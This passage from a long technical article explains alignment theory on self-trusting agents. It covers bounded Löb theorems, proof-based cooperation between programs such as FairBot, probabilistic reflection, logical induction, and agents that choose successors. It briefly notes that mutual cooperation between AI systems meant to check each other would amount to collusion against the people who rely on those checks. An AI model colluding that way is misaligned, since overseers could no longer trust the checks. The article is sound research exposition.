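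The system must be able to express every computable function, use abbreviations in its proofs, and write the number k in about log k characters, as in decimal notation, where a million takes seven digits. The theorem also depends on how long a proof the system needs to verify another proof. Let E(n) be a length such that whenever φ has a proof of at most n characters, the system can prove that it does in at most E(n) characters. The system must also be able to prove that E(n) characters are always enough, which is a bounded form of the provability condition P3.

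The function f must be computable and eventually outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E to be linear in practical proof systems, where checking a proof takes time proportional to its length. In that case f only has to outgrow log k, so f(k) = k and f(k) = √k qualify.

The proof follows the twelve lines of Löb's argument while keeping count of the characters. Take f(k) = k and suppose that E(n) = 10n. A version of the diagonal lemma supplies a formula L(k) that means "if L(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k)". The system can then reason as follows:

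1. One fixed proof establishes what L(k) means for every k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters.
2. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most √k characters. The system can check that proof in at most 10√k characters.
3. Combining these gives a proof of p(k) with about 11√k + log k characters. For large k, this is less than k.
4. By hypothesis, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k). So if L(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k).
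5. This is L(k) itself, so the system has proved L(k) for every large k.
6. The proof in line 5 has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k again adds only about log k characters, so for large k the result has fewer than √k characters.
7. By lines 4 and 6, p(k) holds for every large k.

When k is a million, √k is 1,000, so line 3 needs about 11,000 of the million characters available. The argument works because a general proof hardly grows when the system applies it to a larger number.

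The system has to make these comparisons itself, so it must be able to prove that one length eventually exceeds another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls this requirement "internal domination" and lists it among the things researchers still need to establish for a specific proof system if they want an explicit threshold k̂.

To apply the theorem to the parent, let p(k) be the statement that every action open to a child with search limit k leads to G or ∅. If the parent had a single proof that the child's proofs of p(k) are reliable at every search limit k, it could prove p(k) for every large k. As before, it could then let the child act at random. If p(k) is 0 = 1 for every k, the hypothesis becomes the statement that the system is consistent, and the theorem reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

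Critch's theorem rules out a single proof of self-trust that covers all search limits, and Friedman's bound means that proofs for individual limits cannot be very short. Bounded self-trust is possible only if proofs get longer as they cover more reasoning.

### Two programs that cooperate because they can prove it

The same theorem can help agents whose proofs influence their actions. Its best-known application is to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so the standard prediction for a single game is that both defect.

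Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself achieves mutual cooperation safely, but it defects against a copy whose code has one extra comment. A program that instead runs its opponent's code to see what it does will never finish if the opponent does the same.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

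Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". PA proves □A → B and □B → A from the programs' source code. PA also proves that any proof of "A and B" yields proofs of A and B separately, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B", so both programs find their proofs and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result.

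The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different logics, as long as both logics prove everything that some common system proves, and that system can carry out the argument. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and still cooperates with a FairBot whose logic proves that PA is consistent.

FairBot still needs unlimited time. Critch's bounded version searches only for proofs of at most k characters. Let p(k) be the statement "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so □_k p(k) → p(k) holds for every k. This implication can be proved within the system from the programs' code. The bounded theorem then implies that p(k) is true for all sufficiently large k. If k is very small, the search finds no proof and both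 programs defect.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. About 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

The theorem also applies to programs other than FairBots. A program can extend its search limit according to the length of its opponent's code, to make room for proofs about longer programs. Critch shows that if each of two programs cooperates whenever a proof within its extended limit shows that the other will, both cooperate, given large enough limits. If E is linear, the extension needs to grow only slightly faster than the length of the opponent's code.

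Critch's theorem solves a different problem from the Löbian obstacle, although Ahrenbach describes it as a solution that "leans into Löb". FairBot cooperates because it has a proof that its opponent will. Since the opponent works the same way, a proof that both will cooperate causes them to do so, which makes the proof's conclusion true. A parent agent worries about statements such as 3 + 4 = 8, which no proof can make true. The child's code can guarantee that the child will act on a proof, but not that the action will work.

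Self-fulfilling proofs can also lead to defection, depending on how the programs are written. Critch and colleagues consider a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same theorem, two CUPODs with a large search limit each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot.

Programs that choose randomly can also achieve mutual cooperation. Suppose each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. If the proof-length limit k is large and q is at least 0.5, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent when q is 95 per cent.

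### Weaker assumptions and remaining gaps

Critch and colleagues assumed that checking a proof within the system takes a number of characters proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues replace this assumption with a theorem that, in a specific system based on PA, the length of the check is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the original proof. This is enough because the bounded argument applies the theorem only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is less than k once k is large enough.

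Ignoring constants, k stays above the sixteenth power of its base-2 logarithm only once it passes 10³², so "eventually" can mean a very large k. This figure comes from an upper bound on the resources needed for checking, so the smallest k at which two FairBots cooperate may be far lower. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting by running the search in a weak system and recording where cooperation first appears.

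The running time depends on how the programs search for proofs. Checking every string in alphabetical order takes exponential time, but the theorem holds for any search order. Critch and colleagues note that if the right proof comes first, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run a version with a better search method. Other researchers avoid proofs by having each program simulate its opponent. At each level of simulation, the program has a small chance of acting without simulating further, so the regress ends.

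Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean. The code has about 159,000 lines, mostly written by AI agents. About 96,000 of the lines are for the theorem about how much work it takes to check proofs. They also settled what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD with the same search limit, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD, and in the new system the same exchange turns any proof into another of equal length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit.

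The new work also corrects a 2022 example from Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They stated that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates. But a proof that the program will defect also proves the conditional, because the premise is then false. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and for large k it defects against everyone. The attempt to define an action as acceptable if it is safe or provably acceptable failed for the same reason.

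The remaining gaps mostly involve failed proof searches. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 3 points instead of 2. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. FairBot defects against that program only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. PA cannot prove that this search fails without proving its own consistency, so PrudentBot makes the second check in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

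If a bounded PrudentBot uses the same limit k for both checks, it must prove within k characters that a search for proofs of up to k characters fails. Duclaux and colleagues find that it cooperates with FairBot if this proof fits within the limit, and that both defect if it does not. Which happens depends on the answer to the open question about the length of finite consistency proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work. Between such systems, the kind of cooperation seen in the game would be collusion against the people relying on the checks.

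### When a line of agents can trust itself

A proof can also be self-fulfilling along a line of successors, as in the earlier model of agents that quit, explode or continue. If every agent continues, agent 1 collects payments of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

Suppose agent 1 first checks whether continuing is worth at least 0.9, and each later agent first checks for half the previous agent's threshold. Let φ be the statement that every agent continues. If PA proves φ, it also proves that continuing is worth at least 0.9 to agent 1, since the first four payments alone add up to 0.9375. The same holds for each later agent and its threshold. Every agent's first check then succeeds, so every agent continues. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

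All the agents use PA, and none of them needs the soundness schema. Like the FairBots, they act on a proof that they will act.

The agents quit if the hopeless check on exploding comes first in each list. PA cannot prove that this check fails, so from the assumption that PA proves φ, PA can derive only that either every agent continues or PA is inconsistent. It can no longer prove □φ → φ, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

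A check on quitting that cannot succeed can do less harm. Suppose each agent first checks whether quitting is worth some small positive amount, then whether continuing is worth the same amount. PA cannot prove that the first check will fail for the next agent either. But if it succeeded, the next agent would only quit, and the present agent, agent n, would still have its own payment of 2⁻ⁿ. As long as the amount is no more than that, the argument works and every agent continues.

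If the successor searches only for proofs of up to k characters, its check on exploding is less of a threat, because PA can prove that the check fails. That proof must rule out a contradiction of roughly k characters, so by Friedman's bound it is at least about k^ε characters long. An agent with a much larger search limit than its successor can find the proof and be sure that the successor will not explode. If both have the same limit, nobody yet knows whether the proof fits within it.

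## From proof to probability: probabilistic reflection and logical induction

A parent agent that cannot prove its child's theorems true may still regard them as very probably true, and real agents have to act on probabilities anyway. Probability also looked promising because it might avoid the contradiction that a self-referential sentence causes when a system must either accept or reject it. The system could instead give the sentence an intermediate probability at which the contradiction might disappear.

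Paul Christiano brought this idea to a week-long MIRI workshop and worked it out with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. The title refers to Alfred Tarski's theorem that no language containing arithmetic can define which of its own sentences are true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in that theorem.

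### Knowing a probability to within a margin

Let P(φ) be the probability a system assigns to the sentence φ. The system's language has a symbol for P, so its sentences can refer to their own probabilities. The probabilities must be coherent, which means theorems get probability 1 and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ).

One would like a system that gives φ a probability of 0.3 to be certain that it does. Christiano and colleagues ask for slightly less. Their reflection principle is that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

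> If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.3, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001. The same holds for any margin around 0.3, however small, but the system need not assign probability 1 to the exact value.

Let G be the sentence "the system assigns G a probability of less than 30 per cent". Such a sentence exists by the diagonal lemma.

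- Suppose P(G) is below 30 per cent. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(G) is below 30 per cent. But that is what G asserts, so P(G) is 100 per cent.
- Suppose P(G) is above 30 per cent. The system is then certain that it is above 30 per cent, and so that G is false. P(G) is therefore 0.

Both suppositions lead to contradictions, so P(G) is exactly 30 per cent. The system assigns a probability of 100 per cent to P(G) being extremely close to 30 per cent, but it assigns 30 per cent to "P(G) is below 30 per cent" and 70 per cent to "P(G) is 30 per cent or more". If it were certain of the exact value, it would also be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0 instead of 30 per cent.

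The system therefore cannot be certain of its own reflection principle, much as PA cannot prove its own soundness, even though we can see from outside that the principle holds. If the system were certain of it and also knew that its probabilities were coherent, it could go through the two cases itself and conclude that P(G) is exactly 30 per cent.

Henkin's sentence also has a probabilistic counterpart, "you assign me a probability of more than 50 per cent". By Löb's theorem, PA proves Henkin's sentence, but the reflection principle allows the counterpart to have probability either 1 or 0. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem that would help with sentences of this kind.

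The proof that such a P exists calls one coherent assignment of probabilities a partner of a second if the first gives probability 1 to every statement of the form a < P(φ) < b that is true of the second. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one assignment is its own partner, and this assignment satisfies the reflection principle.

The proof does not show how to calculate the probabilities, and no program can calculate them for arithmetic. A program that calculated them to within 10 percentage points could distinguish the sentences PA proves, which have probability 1, from the sentences PA refutes, which have probability 0. No program can always distinguish these correctly while also giving an answer for every other sentence.

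### The button again

In *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*, a short technical report that MIRI announced in 2014, Fallenstein found that agents relying on the new logic can again put off pressing the button for ever.

For example, suppose there is an endless line of agents, and let Bₙ be the statement that some agent after agent n presses the button. Agent n waits if P assigns Bₙ a probability above 99 per cent, and otherwise presses the button.

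1. Suppose P(Bₙ) is below 99 per cent for some n.
2. Bₙ₊₁ implies Bₙ, so P(Bₙ₊₁) is below 99 per cent as well.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(Bₙ₊₁) is below 99 per cent, and therefore that agent n + 1 presses.
4. The system is then certain of Bₙ, which contradicts line 1.

So P(Bₙ) is at least 99 per cent for every n. If it is 100 per cent for every n, which is possible, all the agents wait. The system then assigns a probability of 100 per cent to some agent pressing the button, but 0 per cent to each particular agent pressing it. This is the probabilistic form of ω-inconsistency, though the probabilities are still coherent. The reflection principle allows this error but doesn't force it.

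Reflective oracles apply the same idea to programs. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device themselves. A program can query whether the probability that another program returns 1 is greater than p. The oracle answers yes if it is greater and no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. A program can even query whether it will return 1 more than half the time and then do the opposite of the answer. This causes no contradiction, because the oracle can answer yes half the time. Agents that use the oracle to choose their best action can treat other agents as ordinary parts of the world, and together they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. But *Reflective oracles and the procrastination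 paradox* shows that the oracle can consistently report that some agent will press the button and that no particular agent will. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) used reflective oracles to construct strategies that a program can approximate ever more closely. Some of these strategies approach an approximate equilibrium even when the players do not know what game they are playing.

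### A market in mathematical statements

The 2013 logic requires perfectly coherent probabilities, which no program can compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm whose probabilities become coherent only in the limit, as it runs forever.

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent someone who is uncertain about a mathematical fact only because they have not had time to work it out. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of the axioms ought to be certain of the digit, even if they have never calculated it.

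A logical inductor treats its probabilities as prices. On day n it offers to buy or sell shares in any sentence φ for Pₙ(φ) dollars, and a share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. By day n, for example, it might have found every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A later and shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), describes the inductor's goal as predicting what the theorem prover will prove or disprove, well before it does.

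Each trader is a program that decides, on each day n, how many shares of various sentences to buy or sell based on their prices. Its running time can grow only polynomially with n. A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. For example, if φ costs less than "not not φ", it can buy φ and sell "not not φ".

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem prover confirms the sentence, the trader gains 50 cents a day, and it has never risked more than it spent before the confirmation. A trader exploits the market if, as here, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

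The theorem prover never settles some sentences, so the definition must also value unsettled shares. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "world", meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that is not ruled out by the theorems found so far. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once the theorem prover proves "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even though it will never settle which sentence pays.

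The logical induction criterion can now be stated in one line:

> No trader that runs in polynomial time exploits the market.

A market that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor. Its prices must reflect any pattern that a fast program can detect, since a trader could otherwise profit from the pattern without limit. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once, but for each particular input n there is a PA proof that traces the program's steps. If the nth such statement were priced below 99 cents on day n for infinitely many n, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the theorem prover to confirm the statement, and make more than a cent. The price of the nth statement on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, even if the program would finish running on input n only long after day n.

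This holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. Where no fast program can find a pattern, the inductor learns the right frequency instead. If the digits of π are in fact hard to predict, it assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm builds one enormous trader out of all the others, and then chooses prices at which it can make almost no money.

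1. It lists all the polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. It cuts off any program that exceeds its limit.
2. It gives each trader budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and treats each combination of a trader and a budget as a separate participant. It scales down the participant's trades so that the participant cannot lose more than its budget in any remaining world.
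3. It combines the participants into a "trading firm". The kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and only the first n traders take part on day n.
4. It sets the day's prices so that the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The firm's total gain is then less than $1, however long the market runs. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because that trader's weighted profits would grow without limit while the weighted losses of all the others could not exceed $2. Since the firm's gain is bounded, no trader exploits the market.

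Setting the prices is the difficult part because they depend on the firm's trades, which in turn depend on the prices. Suppose a rule raises the price of every sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. If the firm's trades vary continuously with the prices, then by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm tries lists of rational prices until it finds one close enough.

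The amount a trader buys or sells therefore has to change continuously with the price. Consider the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy this whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, it would profit at every possible price. A trader whose orders change continuously can't switch from buying to selling without a price in between at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues say this restriction protects the inductor from the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

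### What an inductor believes about its logic and itself

Let Con(k) be the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction with k or fewer symbols. If PA is consistent, then for every computable function f:

> Pₙ(Con(f(n))) → 1 as n grows.

PA proves each of these statements, and a program can write them down quickly because it writes the expression "f(n)" instead of the number. The result therefore follows from what the inductor learns about sequences of theorems. If f(n) is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, the inductor comes to believe by day n that no PA proof of up to that length reaches a contradiction. A proof-based parent would need a proof to get the same assurance, and by Friedman's bound that proof is astronomically long.

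An inductor based on PA also comes to trust ZFC in this way, if ZFC is consistent. But it learns to distrust inconsistent theories, often well before the theorem prover finds the contradiction.

The inductor does not become certain that no proof in PA, however long, ends in a contradiction. PA can neither prove nor refute its own consistency if it is sound, and the inductor's probability for such a sentence always settles strictly between 0 and 1. If the probability fell to 0, a trader could buy a share when the price dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total and accumulate an unlimited number of shares in a sentence that might be true.

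The inductor's knowledge of its own probabilities closely resembles the 2013 reflection principle. Take a sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can write down quickly, ranges from aₙ to bₙ that a program can calculate quickly from the prices, and margins δₙ that shrink to 0. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that:

> If aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ – δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 – εₙ.
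>
> If Pₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ – δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

When the inductor's probability for a sentence is clearly inside or outside a range, it assigns high probability to the correct statement about which is the case. If the probability is very close to the edge, the theorem guarantees nothing. Let Gₙ be the sentence "the inductor assigns Gₙ a probability below 30 per cent on day n". The inductor's probability for Gₙ on day n approaches 30 per cent as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can determine whether it is slightly above or slightly below. Christiano and colleagues derived the same answer, but in logical induction a program calculates it.

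The inductor also assigns probabilities to what its later probabilities will be. Let m be a later day that depends on n, such as 2n or 2ⁿ. As n grows, the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the inductor's day-n expectation of Pₘ(φₙ) approaches zero. For example, if the inductor assigns probability 2/3 to Pₘ(φₙ) being 90 per cent and 1/3 to it being 0, then Pₙ(φₙ) should be about 60 per cent. If it were lower, a trader could buy shares in φₙ now and sell them later at a higher average price.

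The self-trust theorem goes further:

> Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)]

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is a gradual test of whether the later probability exceeds pₙ. It is 0 if the later probability is pₙ or less, then rises steadily to 1 as that probability goes from pₙ to a small amount above it, which is fixed for day n. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

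Dividing both sides by the expected value of Ind shows that the inductor's current probability for φ, given that its later probability for φ will exceed p, is roughly at least p. For example, it may now give φ a probability of only 20 per cent, but about 95 per cent or higher on the assumption that it will later give φ more than 95 per cent. The division is safe only if the inductor now assigns a reasonably high probability to its later probability exceeding p. If that chance shrinks to 0, both sides of the formula do too, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the conditional probability.

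### Why Löb's theorem still holds

Löb's theorem applies when a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ". A logical inductor based on PA adds no theorems to PA. It also does not become certain of the soundness schema, because the schema implies that PA is consistent, and the probability the inductor assigns to PA's consistency converges to a value below 1.

The self-trust theorem concerns a different claim, that a statement is probably true if the inductor later assigns it a high probability. We can test whether a version of Löb's argument turns this claim into a contradiction by replacing "provable" in Löb's proof with "has a probability of at least 95 per cent on day m" and setting φ to 0 = 1.

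1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that means "if Pₘ(L) is at least 95 per cent, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, L is true exactly when Pₘ(L) is below 95 per cent.
2. L and "Pₘ(L) is at least 95 per cent" together imply 0 = 1. If the inductor thought both very likely on day m, it would have to think 0 = 1 likely too.
3. Löb's proof combines the two by using P3 (whatever is provable is provably provable). The corresponding step here would be that if Pₘ(L) is at least 95 per cent, the inductor is nearly certain that it is.
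4. The introspection theorem allows this step only if Pₘ(L) is above 95 per cent by a clear margin. But then the inductor would be nearly certain that L is false, and Pₘ(L) would be close to 0.
5. Pₘ(L) can't stay clearly below 95 per cent either, because the inductor would then be nearly certain that L is true. So Pₘ(L) gets closer and closer to 95 per cent as m grows.
6. The inductor therefore gives about 95 per cent to L and about 5 per cent to "Pₘ(L) is at least 95 per cent". These add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no probability for both being true. The probability of 0 = 1 stays near 0.

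The argument fails at the step that corresponds to the sixth line of Löb's proof. That line holds for an ordinary proof system because the system can check any proof it has found. It can fail for an inductor because, when the inductor's probability is almost exactly 95 per cent, the inductor can fail to determine whether that probability is above or below 95 per cent.

L also shows why the self-trust theorem needs a gradual test. If Pₘ(L) is 95 per cent or more, L is false. On an earlier day, the inductor should therefore give L almost no probability on the assumption that Pₘ(L) will be at least 95 per cent. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would wrongly require it to give L about 95 per cent on that assumption. The gradual test gives almost no weight to later probabilities that are only just above the threshold, so it allows the inductor to distrust its later probability for L.

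### Should one trust one's later self?

Philosophers had already debated whether rational people must trust their later beliefs. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle also known as reflection:

> P(A, given that my later probability for A will be r) = r.

The usual argument that your probabilities should not change in ways you can foresee involves bets. Suppose you now think there is a 1 per cent chance that you can fly, and you know that tomorrow you will think it is 99 per cent. Today you sell a bookmaker a ticket that pays $1 if you can fly, for 1 cent. Tomorrow you buy it back for 99 cents. You have lost 98 cents, whether or not you can fly. A trader could profit from a logical inductor in the same way if the inductor's probabilities changed in ways it could foresee.

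R. A. Briggs argued in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) that self-doubt can nevertheless be rational. If you expect a drug to make you believe tomorrow that you can fly, you should not start believing it today. The bookmaker can still take your money, but Briggs takes this to show that you expect to make a mistake, not that your present beliefs are inconsistent. Van Fraassen's principle is reasonable for people who are sure they will revise their beliefs properly in response to true evidence. Others should correct for the errors they expect to make.

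A logical inductor satisfies Briggs's condition by definition. Pₘ is whatever the same algorithm calculates on day m, with more theorems and more time, so nothing like the drug can affect it. But a physical machine's memory may be damaged, or someone may alter its program. The number it then produces on day m will not be Pₘ, and the self-trust theorem gives no reason to rely on it. An agent that rewrites its own code would first have to establish that the new program still calculates something as reliable as Pₘ, which is a large part of the original problem.

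L is a counterexample to the exact form of van Fraassen's principle even when the inductor works exactly as designed. If the inductor's later probability for L is exactly 95 per cent, L is false, and the inductor can know this in advance. The inductor is therefore sometimes right to doubt its own later probabilities.

### Guarantees in the long run, and only for beliefs

The theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit, so they guarantee nothing about any particular day, such as the day when an agent must decide whether to build a successor. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you set all its prices to 0 on day 23.

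There is also no general way to calculate how long one has to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's probability stays within that margin of 1. We could then test whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which its probability is further from 1 than the program allows. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the probability of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. This would decide provability in PA, which no program can do.

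The algorithm is far too slow to use, and users cannot direct it to a question that matters for a decision. "Logical Induction" compares it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run but resembles many practical methods that combine several predictors. The paper leaves open whether a simplified version with a limited set of fast traders would work well in practice.

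Part of the delay problem also remains. Suppose that no agent in an endless line ever presses the button, but PA cannot prove this. The inductor's probability that somebody will ever press it never falls to 0, however many agents it observes waiting. It does learn to give almost no probability to a press within the next f(n) steps, for any computable f. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method whose beliefs become consistent in the limit can also approach certainty about every true generalisation as it is given more instances.

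A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions, and this is its most important limit for tiling agents. A parent that uses one may expect its child's later probabilities to be accurate, but it also needs to know that the child will use them to choose good actions. To decide whether to build the child or do something else, the parent has to compare what would happen under each option, even though it will take only one. If the parent can already predict its own choice, it assigns the alternative a probability close to 0. The inductor's guarantees then barely constrain the parent's beliefs about what would follow from that alternative. Attempts to build tiling agents from logical inductors have had to deal with this problem.

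## Trusting a successor's decisions as well as its beliefs

A successor can have accurate probabilities and still choose badly. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's coin bet pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails, so it passes the agent's test of being worth at least $20 on average. But suppose a successor with the same test takes the bet only when the coin has landed tails. It earns only $10 each time, although the bet always passes the test.

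The successor's reason for choosing an action would not matter if it acted on a proof, but the reason does matter with averages, because the choice may depend on how the coin landed. The parent therefore needs to know what the bet is worth given that the successor takes it, which is $10 here.

An obvious fix is to make the successor's calculation include everything that influences its choice. A successor that has seen tails then values the bet at $10 and turns it down. If each action it takes is worth at least $20 given what it knows, its actions are also worth at least $20 on average. The extra information can even help. If turning down the bet pays $20, an agent that can't see the coin takes the bet and earns $30 on average, while one that can see it earns $50 on heads and $20 on tails, or $35 on average. But the parent now has to know that the calculation includes everything that affects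 the successor's choice, which is hard to guarantee when an untrusted proposer suggests the actions.

The parent also has to decide how good an action must be. With a threshold of $20, it would approve a successor that settles for $20 when it could have had $50. The threshold may also be impossible to meet, since a successor that sees tails might have no option worth $20. If the parent instead requires only an improvement on a fallback, the standard depends on whose fallback is used. A successor whose fallback is worth $5 would count $10 as an improvement, even if the parent's own fallback was worth $20. Taking a small improvement can also rule out a larger one.

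A requirement to take the best action is even harder for a proof-based agent to meet, because it would have to prove that no other action, including building a different successor, would turn out better. An agent that maximises expected utility needs only estimates. But it has to estimate the value of decisions it cannot predict, and it will keep its own way of deciding only if no other way looks better.

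### Two attempts in 2018

Sam Eisenstat proved an early result of this kind for an agent that uses a logical inductor, the market-like algorithm whose prices no fast trader can exploit. The agent chooses 0 or 1 on every turn, for ever, and its utility depends on the whole sequence. On each turn, it estimates what each choice would be worth if it then carried on as itself, and takes the better one. Eisenstat asked whether it would ever want to let some other fast program, B, choose for a few turns. Under one main assumption, the answer in the long run is no, for any fixed number of turns. (Later turns matter less and less to the total, so the result measures any gain relative to what is still at stake.)

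Suppose the agent has let B choose for three turns and is considering a fourth. If it took back control, it would pick the option it then estimated to be better, so by those estimates its choice would be at least as good as B's. A logical inductor expects its later estimates to be right on average. The agent can therefore conclude in advance that three turns of B are at least as good as four. The same argument shows that two are at least as good as three, and so on down to none.

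The main assumption is that the agent values "whatever I choose" the same as the particular choice it makes, even after turns on which B chose. This would fail in an environment that predicts the agent's choice and punishes it. The agent learns that whatever it chooses earns 0, but it can work out that the other choice would have earned 1. It ends up unable to predict its choice and values each of the two options at one half.

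The result also applies only when the agent can work out B's choices in advance. This excludes any B that responds to its surroundings or thinks as hard as the agent does, so the result avoids most of what the Vingean principle requires. The fixed number of turns is another serious restriction. Handing over 10 turns requires the agent's estimates to be accurate for 1,024 possible histories, and handing over 20 requires it for more than a million. The estimates become accurate only in the limit, so the argument may never cover a number of turns that keeps growing.

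A researcher who writes as Diffractor tried to get around several of these limits in *Probabilistic Tiling Preliminary Attempt* (2018). In this construction, a program outputs an action together with the program that will run on the next turn. The agent picks the pair with the highest expected utility, given that it takes the action. Diffractor's proof that it will keep choosing successors that decide in the same way uses four assumptions:

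- The agent values "whatever action I take" the same as the particular action it will take.
- The environment is fair. Learning that the agent itself has chosen an action does not change the expected value of a rival program's plan that begins with the same action.
- By the next turn, the agent can compute what any rival program under consideration would do, and can do the same.
- Given its present action, the agent's estimate of an outcome equals the average of the estimates it expects to have on the next turn.

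To illustrate the need for copying, Diffractor describes an environment that rewards a "hamster dance". The agent only half remembers the steps, but a rival program can perform them all. If the agent can compute the rival's next move, it can perform the dance and keep its own way of deciding; otherwise, it has good reason to turn itself into the rival.

To the agent, handing over to a rival never looks strictly better than handing over to another maximiser. On the next turn, the maximiser could compute the rival's action and choice of successor, and would choose the same pair unless it found a better one. By the next turn's estimates, the maximiser therefore does at least as well as the rival. The agent trusts those estimates, so it must already rate the maximiser at least as highly. This argument involves only the next turn, and the agent never has to predict what its successor will do.

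The proof needs exact equalities, but logical inductors satisfy such equalities only in the limit, so errors could build up along a line of successors. The fourth assumption is also false for conditions in general. Diffractor thought it plausible when the agent will know by the next turn whether the condition holds, but later became less confident.

The agent may also hold false beliefs about actions it never takes. For example, it might believe that it would take a certain action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect the action to end badly, never take it, and never find out that it was wrong. The usual remedy is exploration, which means occasionally taking an action that does not look best. But a successor that explores can do worse than the rival, so the proof fails. Diffractor also did not know whether such agents would put off pressing the button for ever.

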